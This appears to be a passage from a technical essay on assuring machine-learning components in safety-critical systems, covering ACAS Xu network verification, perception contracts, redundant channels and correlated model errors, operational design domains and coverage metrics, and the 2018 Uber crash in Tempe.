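Those networks belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. For horizontal conflicts, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that no turn is necessary. The original system looks up its advice in large tables, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace them. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use.

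Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write a property directly in terms of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) gives the example that the system should not raise an alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A minimum distance, a minimum speed for one aircraft and a maximum speed for the other define the input set. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, a report on a contest between verification tools, describes ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. The first tools took between seconds and days per task and never finished some, while the contest allowed 116 seconds per task.

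A network can satisfy every property it was checked for and still give the wrong advice in states those properties don't cover. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the tables call for no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where they call for a turn. Some disagreements may be harmless, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one, but checking the ten properties does not show which ones are.

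A proof about single outputs does not show that two aircraft stay apart, because that depends on the whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft move. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer link a network to a control model that already has a safety proof, which can extend the guarantee to an unlimited time.

### Networks where the proof holds, tables elsewhere

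Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treat the tables themselves as the specification. Their hybrid design works as follows:

1. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighboring table entries.
2. For each box, a verification tool calculates which advisories the network can give anywhere inside it. The box passes if the table gives each of these advisories at one or more of its corners.
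3. A fast approximate tool took about 15 minutes to go through the boxes. Exact tools then spent 48 to 63 hours on those it had left undecided.
4. The aircraft stores the table entries for every box without a proof. In flight, a small program finds the current box and consults the stored entries if there are any, and the network otherwise.

This resembles runtime switching to a fallback, except that engineers know before takeoff exactly where the switch will happen.

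The full tables need about 4 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports the memory figures for two versions of the 2021 design and adds its own hybrids for two simplified, open-source relatives of the system:

| Design | Networks | Stored table entries | Where agreement is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 hybrid, equal layers | 122 MB | 162 kB | Throughout the checked boxes |
| 2021 hybrid, shrinking layers | 218 MB | 39 kB | Throughout the checked boxes |
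| Simplified horizontal system | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | At grid points |
| Simplified vertical system | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | At grid points |

The figures for the 2021 design are hard to reconcile with other accounts. Its text puts the stored entries at about 4 kB. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network* (2022) gives less than 3 MB for the original 45 networks. That matches the size of their weights, since 45 networks with about 13,300 four-byte numbers each take up 2.4 MB. Whichever figures are right, the hybrid needs far less memory than the tables.

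The proof covers only part of the system. Damour and colleagues fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. Fixing the speeds reduced the number of boxes from about 36.8 million to 304,000. Damour and colleagues justify this choice by saying that these speeds are usually the worst case. Safety at every other speed depends on that judgment, which the verification tools did not check.

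The newer hybrids match their tables only at grid points, so the software rounds each flight state to the nearest grid point before passing it to the hybrid. This rounding creates fibers, but at least the engineers choose the size of the fibers.

A complete table makes these proofs possible, but it also weakens the case for using a network. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables into decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once and reproduce every advisory exactly. One table with nearly 90 million states became a diagram of 483,638 nodes.

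### Why pictures are different

A camera picture is also a list of numbers, but there is no known formula over those numbers for "a pedestrian is present". A pedestrian can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size, in any clothes and partly hidden by a car. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train a network to detect pedestrians.

Verification tools can prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a particular picture stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out some erratic behavior near that picture. But a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every picture is perfectly robust, and a person who appears in a new place changes some pixels by more than the small amount, so the proof doesn't cover the new picture. Large networks are also harder to verify.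 Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, describe the vision software in their two flight systems as well beyond the capabilities of network verification tools.

### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues therefore prove the safety of the rest of the system under an assumption about the vision software. A perception contract specifies, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of values that the software may report. The argument has two parts:

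- Conformance: in every environment under consideration, the reported value lies in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: the system stays safe whichever value in *M*(*x*) the controller receives.

The car that drives toward a wall at 20 m/s needs 26.7 meters to stop. If the contract limits the error in the reported distance to 5 meters, and the car brakes when the reported distance falls to 32 meters, the true distance is at least 27 meters and the car stops in time, ignoring delays. This proof does not involve pixels. If fog increases the error to 10 meters, the true distance may be only 22 meters when the car brakes, and it can hit the wall. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the error is at most 5 meters no longer holds.

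A missing distinction limits how small this error bound can be. Suppose wax at 60 °C and wax at 80 °C can produce the same picture. Any estimate from that picture is off by at least 10 °C in one of the two cases, so a correct bound must be at least 10 °C. With a bound of 10 °C, the robot has to lift the pan whenever the estimate reaches 62 °C to keep the wax within the 72 °C limit. If the engineers measured the error only on wax near 60 °C, they might find a bound of 1 °C. They could then complete the proof, but the robot could still leave overheated wax on the plate.

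In practice, the bound comes from samples. Li and colleagues fit the contract to sampled states and environments and use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how often the software conforms to it. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but their algorithm uses the same samples for both steps. Even 99 percent conformance allows 18 violations per minute at 30 pictures per second.

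Their method also searches for environments in which the proof works. For a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 meters away, it identified safe ranges of conditions and showed that a low sun can make the landing unsafe. It could reveal this because the researchers had included the direction of light among the conditions they varied.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use contracts in reverse during operation. Their method calculates all the states that could have produced the reported value and acts on the most dangerous one. If the contract holds, this set contains every state that the vision software cannot distinguish from the true one. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, earlier landed a quadcopter using a similar learned set, which contains the true state with high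 probability.

Miao and colleagues tested their method on simulated cars that follow another vehicle in rain and fog. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented this in 33 of them and increased the completion time by 2.8 percent on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to states that their learned set wrongly omitted. They also rely on experts to name the most important environmental factors, so a factor the experts overlook can make the set too small.

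### Do verifiers escape the limits on classifiers?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, claims that verification avoids a limit that applies to every classifier. The paper considers a system that repeatedly changes its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. The gate must keep the expected number of unsafe changes it accepts finite, while the number of safe changes it accepts must grow without limit. Scrivens proves that no classifier can meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it uses and the permitted risk at step *n* falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ, for some *p* above 1.

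The proposed alternative is a "ball verifier":

1. Start with a controller *θ*₀ that has passed a set of simulated scenarios, and measure its smallest distance *m* to any obstacle.
2. Find a number *L* such that changing the parameters by a distance *r* moves the robot's path by at most *L* · *r*.
3. Accept any controller whose parameters are closer to *θ*₀ than *m* ÷ *L*. Its path differs by less than *m*, so it cannot reach an obstacle.

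The proof is correct for the scenarios in the set. In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), these are 100 fixed pairs of start and target positions for a simulated robot. Scrivens acknowledges this restriction and correctly replies that a classifier's guarantee also holds only for its training distribution. Neither gate's guarantee therefore covers an obstacle in a new place.

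The two gates also receive different information. In the theory, the classifier receives a short list of features, while the verifier receives all the parameters along with *θ*₀, *m* and *L*. The companion paper gives some classifiers all 240 raw parameters, and they still accept unsafe changes. But these classifiers learn from labeled examples and aren't given the measured distance to the obstacles or the limit on how far the path can move.

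The ball verifier is a classifier in the theorem's sense, since it accepts or rejects changes by one number, their distance from *θ*₀. The theorem does not apply, because it assumes that any group of feature values containing safe changes also contains unsafe ones. That assumption is false for this feature, since every change inside the ball is safe for the listed scenarios. A classifier using the same distance and threshold would do equally well, so the verifier's advantage comes from access to *θ*₀, *m* and *L*. A verifier limited to the classifier's overlapping features would face the same limit as the classifier.

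The size of the changes in the experiment also favors the verifier. The ball had a radius of 0.0073, while the changes that the classifiers judged were typically about 0.155 long, or 21 times the radius. The ball verifier accepted none of the changes at that size, but it accepted all 500 when they were 30 times smaller.

### Variables outside the specification

A proof can cover every case in its specification and still provide no evidence about a variable that the specification omits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* assumes that every aircraft in the area broadcasts its position. Perfect agreement with the tables is no evidence about how the network handles a glider without a transmitter, because the glider never appears in the inputs. The paper also describes the operating conditions using the network's input variables, whereas some earlier descriptions included the pilot's reaction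 time. A network can therefore match its table everywhere and still give advice too late for a pilot who reacts slowly.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list formal methods as one of several kinds of evidence. They also want evidence that the component is correct with respect to a "validated functional intent", which means someone has to check the requirements themselves against what the system is for.

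In the camera-landing example, the state describes the aircraft's motion, the environment describes the light, and the requirement is a safe corridor down to the runway. None of these changes when an airport closes the runway and paints a large X on it. If the vision software still reports the aircraft's position within the contract's bound, the proof still holds and the aircraft lands precisely on the closed runway.

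## Redundant channels and the failures they share

Safety engineers rarely rely on one component. They add a second channel, a separate chain of equipment and software for the same task, so that one channel can catch a danger that the other misses. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself, so the system misses a danger only if both fail on the same demand (an occasion when the system has to act).

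### What multiplying failure rates assumes

Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely, they fail together on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. The cause may be a shared power supply, a shared sensor or a requirement that both teams misunderstood. If 5 percent of each channel's failures have a common cause, the joint failure rate is

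0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is 51 failures in a million demands, about 50 times as many as with independent channels. Nearly all of them come from the first term, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would still leave about 50.

Channels can also fail together without sharing any part, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, each channel fails on a tenth of these, and neither fails on the rest. Each channel again fails once in 1,000 demands. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard demands, or one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates. In general,

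P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two channels' probabilities of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive if both tend to be high on the same demands.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. They also showed that a second program can improve reliability considerably on average. However, the experiments could not provide the covariance for a particular system, which assessors would need to calculate its failure rate.

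### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using the probability that the second channel is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one design fault. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so assessors might believe that it has no design faults and express their remaining doubt as a probability of imperfection.

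Let *a* be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and *b* the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
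3. Imperfection is a fixed property of B, not an event on a particular demand. Once *a* and *b* are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this demand. The system therefore fails with probability at most *a* · *b*.

Hard demands don't affect this argument, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A.

Assessors do not know *a* and *b* exactly, however, and a single doubt can affect both estimates. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* that something common defeats both channels:

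P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) · *a* · *b*

They consider 10⁻⁵ plausible for *C*, 10⁻³ for *a* and 10⁻² for *b*, so *C* + *ab* comes to about two failures in 100,000 demands. Reducing both *a* and *b* to 10⁻⁴ would shrink their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000 because of *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the lowest probability anyone should claim for common-cause faults.

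"Perfect" here means that the channel never violates the properties that matter for safety. A proof that the channel meets its specification is strong evidence of perfection only if the specification is right. If the system has to abort the approach to a closed runway, the verified laser detector is certainly imperfect, because it cannot detect the painted X. Then *b* is 1, and the bound is no better than the failure rate of the other channel. If the other channel has never learned what the X means, both channels fail on every approach to a closed runway.

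An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how an omission in the requirements can defeat redundancy. Two computers managed fuel transfer between tanks, with the one rated healthier in control. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

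The bound can apply to a learned channel paired with a simple verified one. It does not help with two neural networks, because neither is plausibly perfect. Engineers who pair two networks need evidence about how often they fail together.

### Six camera channels on a freight train

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) rely heavily on such evidence in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* to argue that obstacle detection with cameras alone can be safe enough for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary tracks. Signaling equipment already keeps other trains away, so the system only has to find unexpected obstacles such as people, cars or fallen trees.

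Their target is at most one missed obstacle per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). They associate this with safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of four, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so it misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

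Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, and that an obstacle or a badly degraded picture occurs twice a day. If the channels are independent, a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of these cases, and three modules together miss 0.0016³. The last row of the table adds a common cause to their figures.

| Design | Share of cases missed | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
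| One module | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Most that the target allows | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules, if all six channels share 5 percent of their misses | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target if the channels are independent, but about 1,700 times worse if they share 5 percent of their misses. The second result is slightly worse than that of a single module of independent channels. If all six channels share just 3 in every 100,000 of a channel's misses, the design fails to meet the target.

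Hard cases would have the same effect. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is so dark that each channel has a 50 percent chance of detecting it. This adds about 0.05 percentage points to each channel's miss rate, which hardly anyone would notice next to 4 percent. But all six channels would miss one in 64 of these dark obstacles, and those misses alone would be 13 times the target.

The case for independence therefore needs to be very strong. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose a statistical test for the two channels in a module. For each test picture, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If so, Gleirscher et al. conclude that the channels' misses are independent too.

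Channels that use different pixels can still fail together. Peleska and colleagues give the example of one channel that recognizes a vehicle by its wheels and another that recognizes it by its radiator grille. A fallen tree has neither, so both channels may miss it. A chi-squared test that finds no dependence between the channels also does not show that they are independent, least of all at a level of 3 in 100,000.

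Weather can also cause the channels to fail together, as the researchers acknowledge. They expect at least one channel to detect fog or a sandstorm and stop the train, because the images would then show no shapes or only noise. Thin haze that hides only a distant person might not trigger this check.

Engineers could instead measure the joint miss rate. By the rule of three, they would need about 2.5 million independent obstacles with no joint misses to support the target with 95 percent confidence. At two obstacles a day, one train would take about 3,400 years to encounter that many. Staged scenes would be faster, but in 2023 no public collection of railway obstacle pictures existed. The analysis shows how safe six camera channels would be if they were independent, but not that they are. Peleska and colleagues note that the rail standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against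 random hardware faults, and they rely on newer standards for the learned part.

### How often learned models fail together

Recent measurements give little reason to expect learned models to fail independently. Most were made on general-purpose question-answering models, so their figures do not carry over to a train, but they show how easily models come to make the same mistakes.

Running the same model twice adds almost no redundancy. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked multimodal language models to list the objects in a picture several times. On the object-detection datasets, 76 to 99 percent of the objects a model missed were missing from all of its answers. Adding a second, different model improved the results.

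Even models from different families tend to fail on the same questions. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 multimodal models from eight families, grouped by shared architecture and training methods. The correlation between two models' correctness on the same questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. On one test, the 17 models provided about as much information as three independent ones. All 17 were wrong on 1.1 percent of the questions, whereas with independent errors this would happen on fewer than one question in a billion. Some of those questions may be unclear, but that would also be a common cause of failure.

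Separate image encoders do not prevent shared mistakes either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes pictures for which three separately trained models with different encoders confidently gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Improving each channel may therefore reduce joint failures by less than the individual error rates suggest.

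Engineers also cannot calculate how often three or more channels will all fail together from data on pairs of channels alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and measured how often all of them failed on the same question. In open-ended mathematics, programming and science, an estimate from pairwise correlations was 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. For a safety function, testers should therefore count the cases that every channel misses.

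### What the channels have to sense

When a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same camera picture, a second model that reads only this picture either fails whenever the first one does or raises a false alarm in the safe situation, however differently it was trained. Bansal and colleagues likewise argue that repeating a computation leaves a system open to correlated design faults, and they recommend different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

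With two sensors *g*₁ and *g*₂, a pair of channels confuses the states *x* and *x′* only if *g*₁(*x*) = *g*₁(*x′*) and *g*₂(*x*) = *g*₂(*x′*). A second sensor can therefore split a fiber that no second model could. Nuclear engineers have long applied this idea by basing separate protection channels on temperature, pressure and flow. Whether a given addition helps depends on where the distinction was lost:

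| Danger that the first camera model misses | Second model on the same camera | Laser detector |
|---|---|---|
| Person without a vest | Helps if its training pictures include such people | Helps |
| Painted X on a closed runway | Helps if its training pictures include closed runways | Does not help |
| Person hidden by dense fog | Does not help | Helps only at very short range |
| Rice in an opaque bottle | Does not help | Does not help |

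Channels with different sensors can still share a failure if they learn from the same scenes. If the railway trained a second network on laser data from its work sites, that network could also come to rely on safety vests, as the camera network did, because the vests' reflective strips return a strong laser signal. The verified laser detector avoids this problem because it is not trained.

The voting rule must also suit the sensors. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels, the train could accept agreement between two of three modules, which would reduce needless stops. That rule works badly when only one channel can detect a danger. If a camera, a laser detector and a radar vote on whether a runway is open, only the camera can detect the painted X, and the other two outvote it. Bugaud found a similar effect on 2.5 percent of the questions in one test, where the best single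 model was right but a weighted vote of all 17 was always wrong.

Stopping for any single alarm would preserve the camera's warning, but the train would also stop for every false alarm. If each of six channels raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the train makes a needless stop about every 167 hours. To choose between these rules, designers have to know which channels can detect each danger.

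## Listing the distinctions in advance through hazard analysis and the operating domain

Designers need a list of dangers before they can match them to channels, and hazard analysis should produce that list before anyone trains a model. Engineers start with a possible harm, work out which conditions could lead to it, and turn each condition into requirements for sensors and data. They record the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), the written list of those in which a component has to work.

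### From a hazard to a data requirement

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), followed most of this process in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. They used a drone in place of an air taxi. A learned detector searches the drone's camera images for people on the landing site, and the air taxi must abort the landing if anyone is there.

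The hazard is landing on a person. One condition that could lead to it is a camera that is too high. If a person measures 40 pixels across in a picture from 20 meters, the same person measures 16 pixels from 50 meters and 10 from 80. Height therefore becomes an ODD parameter, with a range of 20 to 50 meters. The drone also has to measure it. Satellite navigation gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the researchers added a terrain map and subtracted the height of the ground. The other parameters follow in the same way:

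| Why the detector might miss a person | ODD parameter | What the drone uses to check it | What the training pictures need |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look too small | Height of 20 to 50 m | Satellite position and terrain map | People from all these heights |
| Motion blurs the picture | Speed of up to 10 m/s | Measured velocity | Pictures at all these speeds |
| People appear from an unusual angle | Camera tilt of up to 10° | Measured tilt of the aircraft | People at all these angles |
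| The background is unfamiliar | Position inside a marked area | Satellite position | The surfaces in that area |

The researchers chose the ranges from engineering judgment and the training data they had, so the ranges describe where the detector should work and don't cover all the conditions an air taxi needs. To land, an air taxi has to descend through the last 20 meters, where the detector is outside its ODD. If someone walks onto the site during that descent, another safeguard has to prevent an accident.

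Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Developers first describe how people will use the whole system and under what conditions. They then decide which functions to give to learned components and derive an ODD for each component. The ODD is a table that lists the range and distribution of each attribute and, where possible, the sensor that reports it. A reviewer can use the sensor column to look for missing sensors, as with the wheels in the 500-foot warning.

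To find the attributes, developers go through the surroundings layer by layer and trace each signal's path to the sensor, noting everything that could affect the signal. They also consult standards, experts and existing datasets. The procedure assumes that any attribute missing from the table has no effect, and Werner and colleagues say developers must validate this assumption. Developers can do so for attributes they considered and rejected, but not for ones they never thought of.

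The length of the list depends on who writes it. For horizontal collision avoidance, an earlier EASA research project listed six attributes. Werner and colleagues list roughly three times as many, including all six. Their additions include how fast the aircraft can turn and whether the other aircraft is an airplane. Without that second attribute, the shorter list would also include helicopters.

Each listed attribute also needs a realistic value. Werner and colleagues list the pilot's reaction time but, following earlier research, set it to zero seconds, which would put every flight with a human pilot outside the ODD.

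### Data inside, at the edge of and outside the domain

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) classify data by their position relative to the ODD. They distinguish parameters of the environment, the aircraft's operation and the system's health, such as whether a sensor has failed. Their example is a takeoff component whose ODD has only two parameters, altitude (−1,300 to 15,000 feet) and speed (Mach 0 to 0.4).

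| Category | Position relative to the ODD | Takeoff example | Does a range check detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 feet | No alarm needed |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.4 at 5,000 feet | Yes, as an extreme value |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet | Yes, as extreme values |
| Outlier | Outside | Mach 0.5 at 5,000 feet | Yes |
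| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 | No |
| Novelty | Inside only because a parameter is missing from the ODD | Takeoff in unusually warm air | No |

The last category contains the distinctions that nobody named, and air temperature can be one of them. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. An aircraft at 100 meters per second flies at Mach 0.31 when the air is at −13 °C and at Mach 0.29 when it is at 27 °C. A component that receives only altitude and Mach number, and was trained only in the cold air, would respond to the warm takeoff as if the aircraft were flying at 93 meters per second. At the same altitude, a takeoff at 100 meters per second in the warm air and one at 93 meters per second in the cold air are on the same fiber, because they give the component the same input.

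Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may not detect novelty data in operation, because if engineers had known what to monitor, they would have included it in the operational design domain. The monitor may still detect the consequences if the component's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, the best protection is a thorough search for parameters during development.

### Monitoring the domain in flight

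Torens and colleagues built two monitors for their person detector. The first checks the four parameters in the table above. The second checks each picture's brightness, color saturation, contrast and amount of edges against the training pictures. A switch marks the detector's answer as trustworthy only if both checks pass.

The researchers tested this setup in 12 flights in October 2022, all but the first with mannequins on the ground, and recorded 6,993 pictures. They deliberately left the ODD in some flights, for example by flying at 80 meters or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In one flight, they blurred the picture with adhesive tape on the lens. They conclude that monitoring the ODD can support performance and safety.

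The monitors cover only the parameters the researchers listed. Each mannequin stood on a gray base plate that blends in with the concrete and is barely visible from above. A person in gray clothes could blend in the same way. The monitors might not flag the picture, because the height, speed, tilt and position would be within their ranges and the person would hardly change the brightness or contrast of the whole picture. The researchers would have to add the contrast between people and the ground as a separate parameter, with training pictures that cover its range.

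Simulation can help refine the list. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe a loop in which scenarios are generated from the ODD and simulated with a monitor running, and engineers adjust the ODD according to the results. Their simulator varies daylight, rain, snow and fog. It can show, for example, that fog matters more than expected, but it cannot show the effect of conditions it leaves out.

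### Complete and representative data

EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of its concept paper on machine learning. In the concept paper, the agency asks for data that are complete, meaning they cover the whole ODD, and representative, meaning they have the same distribution as the conditions in use. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) quote the second issue as calling for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", but add that it does not settle how to demonstrate this coverage.

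The two goals can conflict. Suppose 1 percent of landings take place in fog, and a component makes mistakes on 1 percent of clear pictures and 20 percent of foggy ones. A representative set of 1,000 pictures gives an average error rate of about 1.2 percent, but contains only about ten foggy pictures, too few to measure the error rate in fog well. If half the pictures show fog, engineers can measure that rate well, but the average rises to 10.5 percent, far above the rate in use. They can resolve this by reporting the two error rates separately and weighting them by how often each condition occurs to estimate the overall rate.

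The MLEAP consortium, which studied the approval of machine learning for EASA until 2024, describes the same trade-off. It tested data-evaluation methods on collision-avoidance tables, images and speech, and found that none was sufficient alone. It recommends that engineers take requirements first from the operational design domain, to decide what data to collect before training, and then from the trained model's mistakes, to find where to improve the data. Experts have to interpret the results throughout.

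The consortium also points out that engineers cannot objectively estimate how complete their data are without knowing exactly what the data should capture. They therefore need the full list of conditions before they can show that the data cover them.

### Measuring coverage

Stefani and colleagues, also at DLR, turn completeness into a number. Their method, published in April 2026, has five steps:

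1. Merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow, if this does not hide a safety-relevant distinction.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, from physics or from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Divide each parameter's range into bins, with smaller bins where small differences matter more.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test case, then create new tests for the empty ones.

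The coverage score is the number of tested combinations divided by the number required. Only a score of 100 percent counts as complete.

They applied the method to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these inputs into bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They then fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000.

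Physical limits reduce this number further. The aircraft can climb or descend no faster than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a conflict means coming within 100 feet vertically. If ten seconds remain and the other aircraft flies level, a conflict is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most 100 + 10 × 53.3 = 633 feet. Removing combinations with larger differences, and those in which the aircraft are moving apart, left 76,416. Existing simulation data with 1.97 million entries covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6 percent. The simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that even a large dataset may cover little of an ODD.

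Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination is true only if the other aircraft flies level. If it can climb or descend just as fast, the limit at ten seconds rises to 1,167 feet by their formula. An aircraft descending below another also isn't moving away if the one above descends faster. A score of 100 percent on the remaining combinations would therefore provide no evidence about these encounters.

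A combination counts as covered after a single test, even if the component gives the wrong answer. The researchers therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also note that the score measures coverage of the inputs, not of the learned representation, where different inputs may end up close together. Engineers can test for this with matched pairs of scenes once they have named the distinction.

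A missing parameter does not affect the score, because both the tested and the required combinations come from the listed parameters. Suppose the ODD of a runway detector has ten parameters with five levels each, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If nobody listed whether a runway is closed, the engineers could test every combination on open runways only and score 100 percent. Adding "open or closed" as an eleventh parameter would double the number of combinations to 19,531,250 and lower the score for the same tests to 50 percent.

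### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber allowed automated driving only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways, in heavy rain or snow, or on snow-covered roads. It set no limits for lighting. The Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was on a dry, mapped route at about 44 mph, so it met all these conditions. But the woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

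The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then had to classify her and predict her path:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighboring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighboring lane |
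| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's path |

The software predicted paths partly from the usual goal of each class of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally follows the lane. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians and tracked their movement. But it never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification.

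The automated driving system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to keep the system from reacting to false alarms. The vehicle was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

The missing distinction was one of several failures. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Other factors the board cited included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk.

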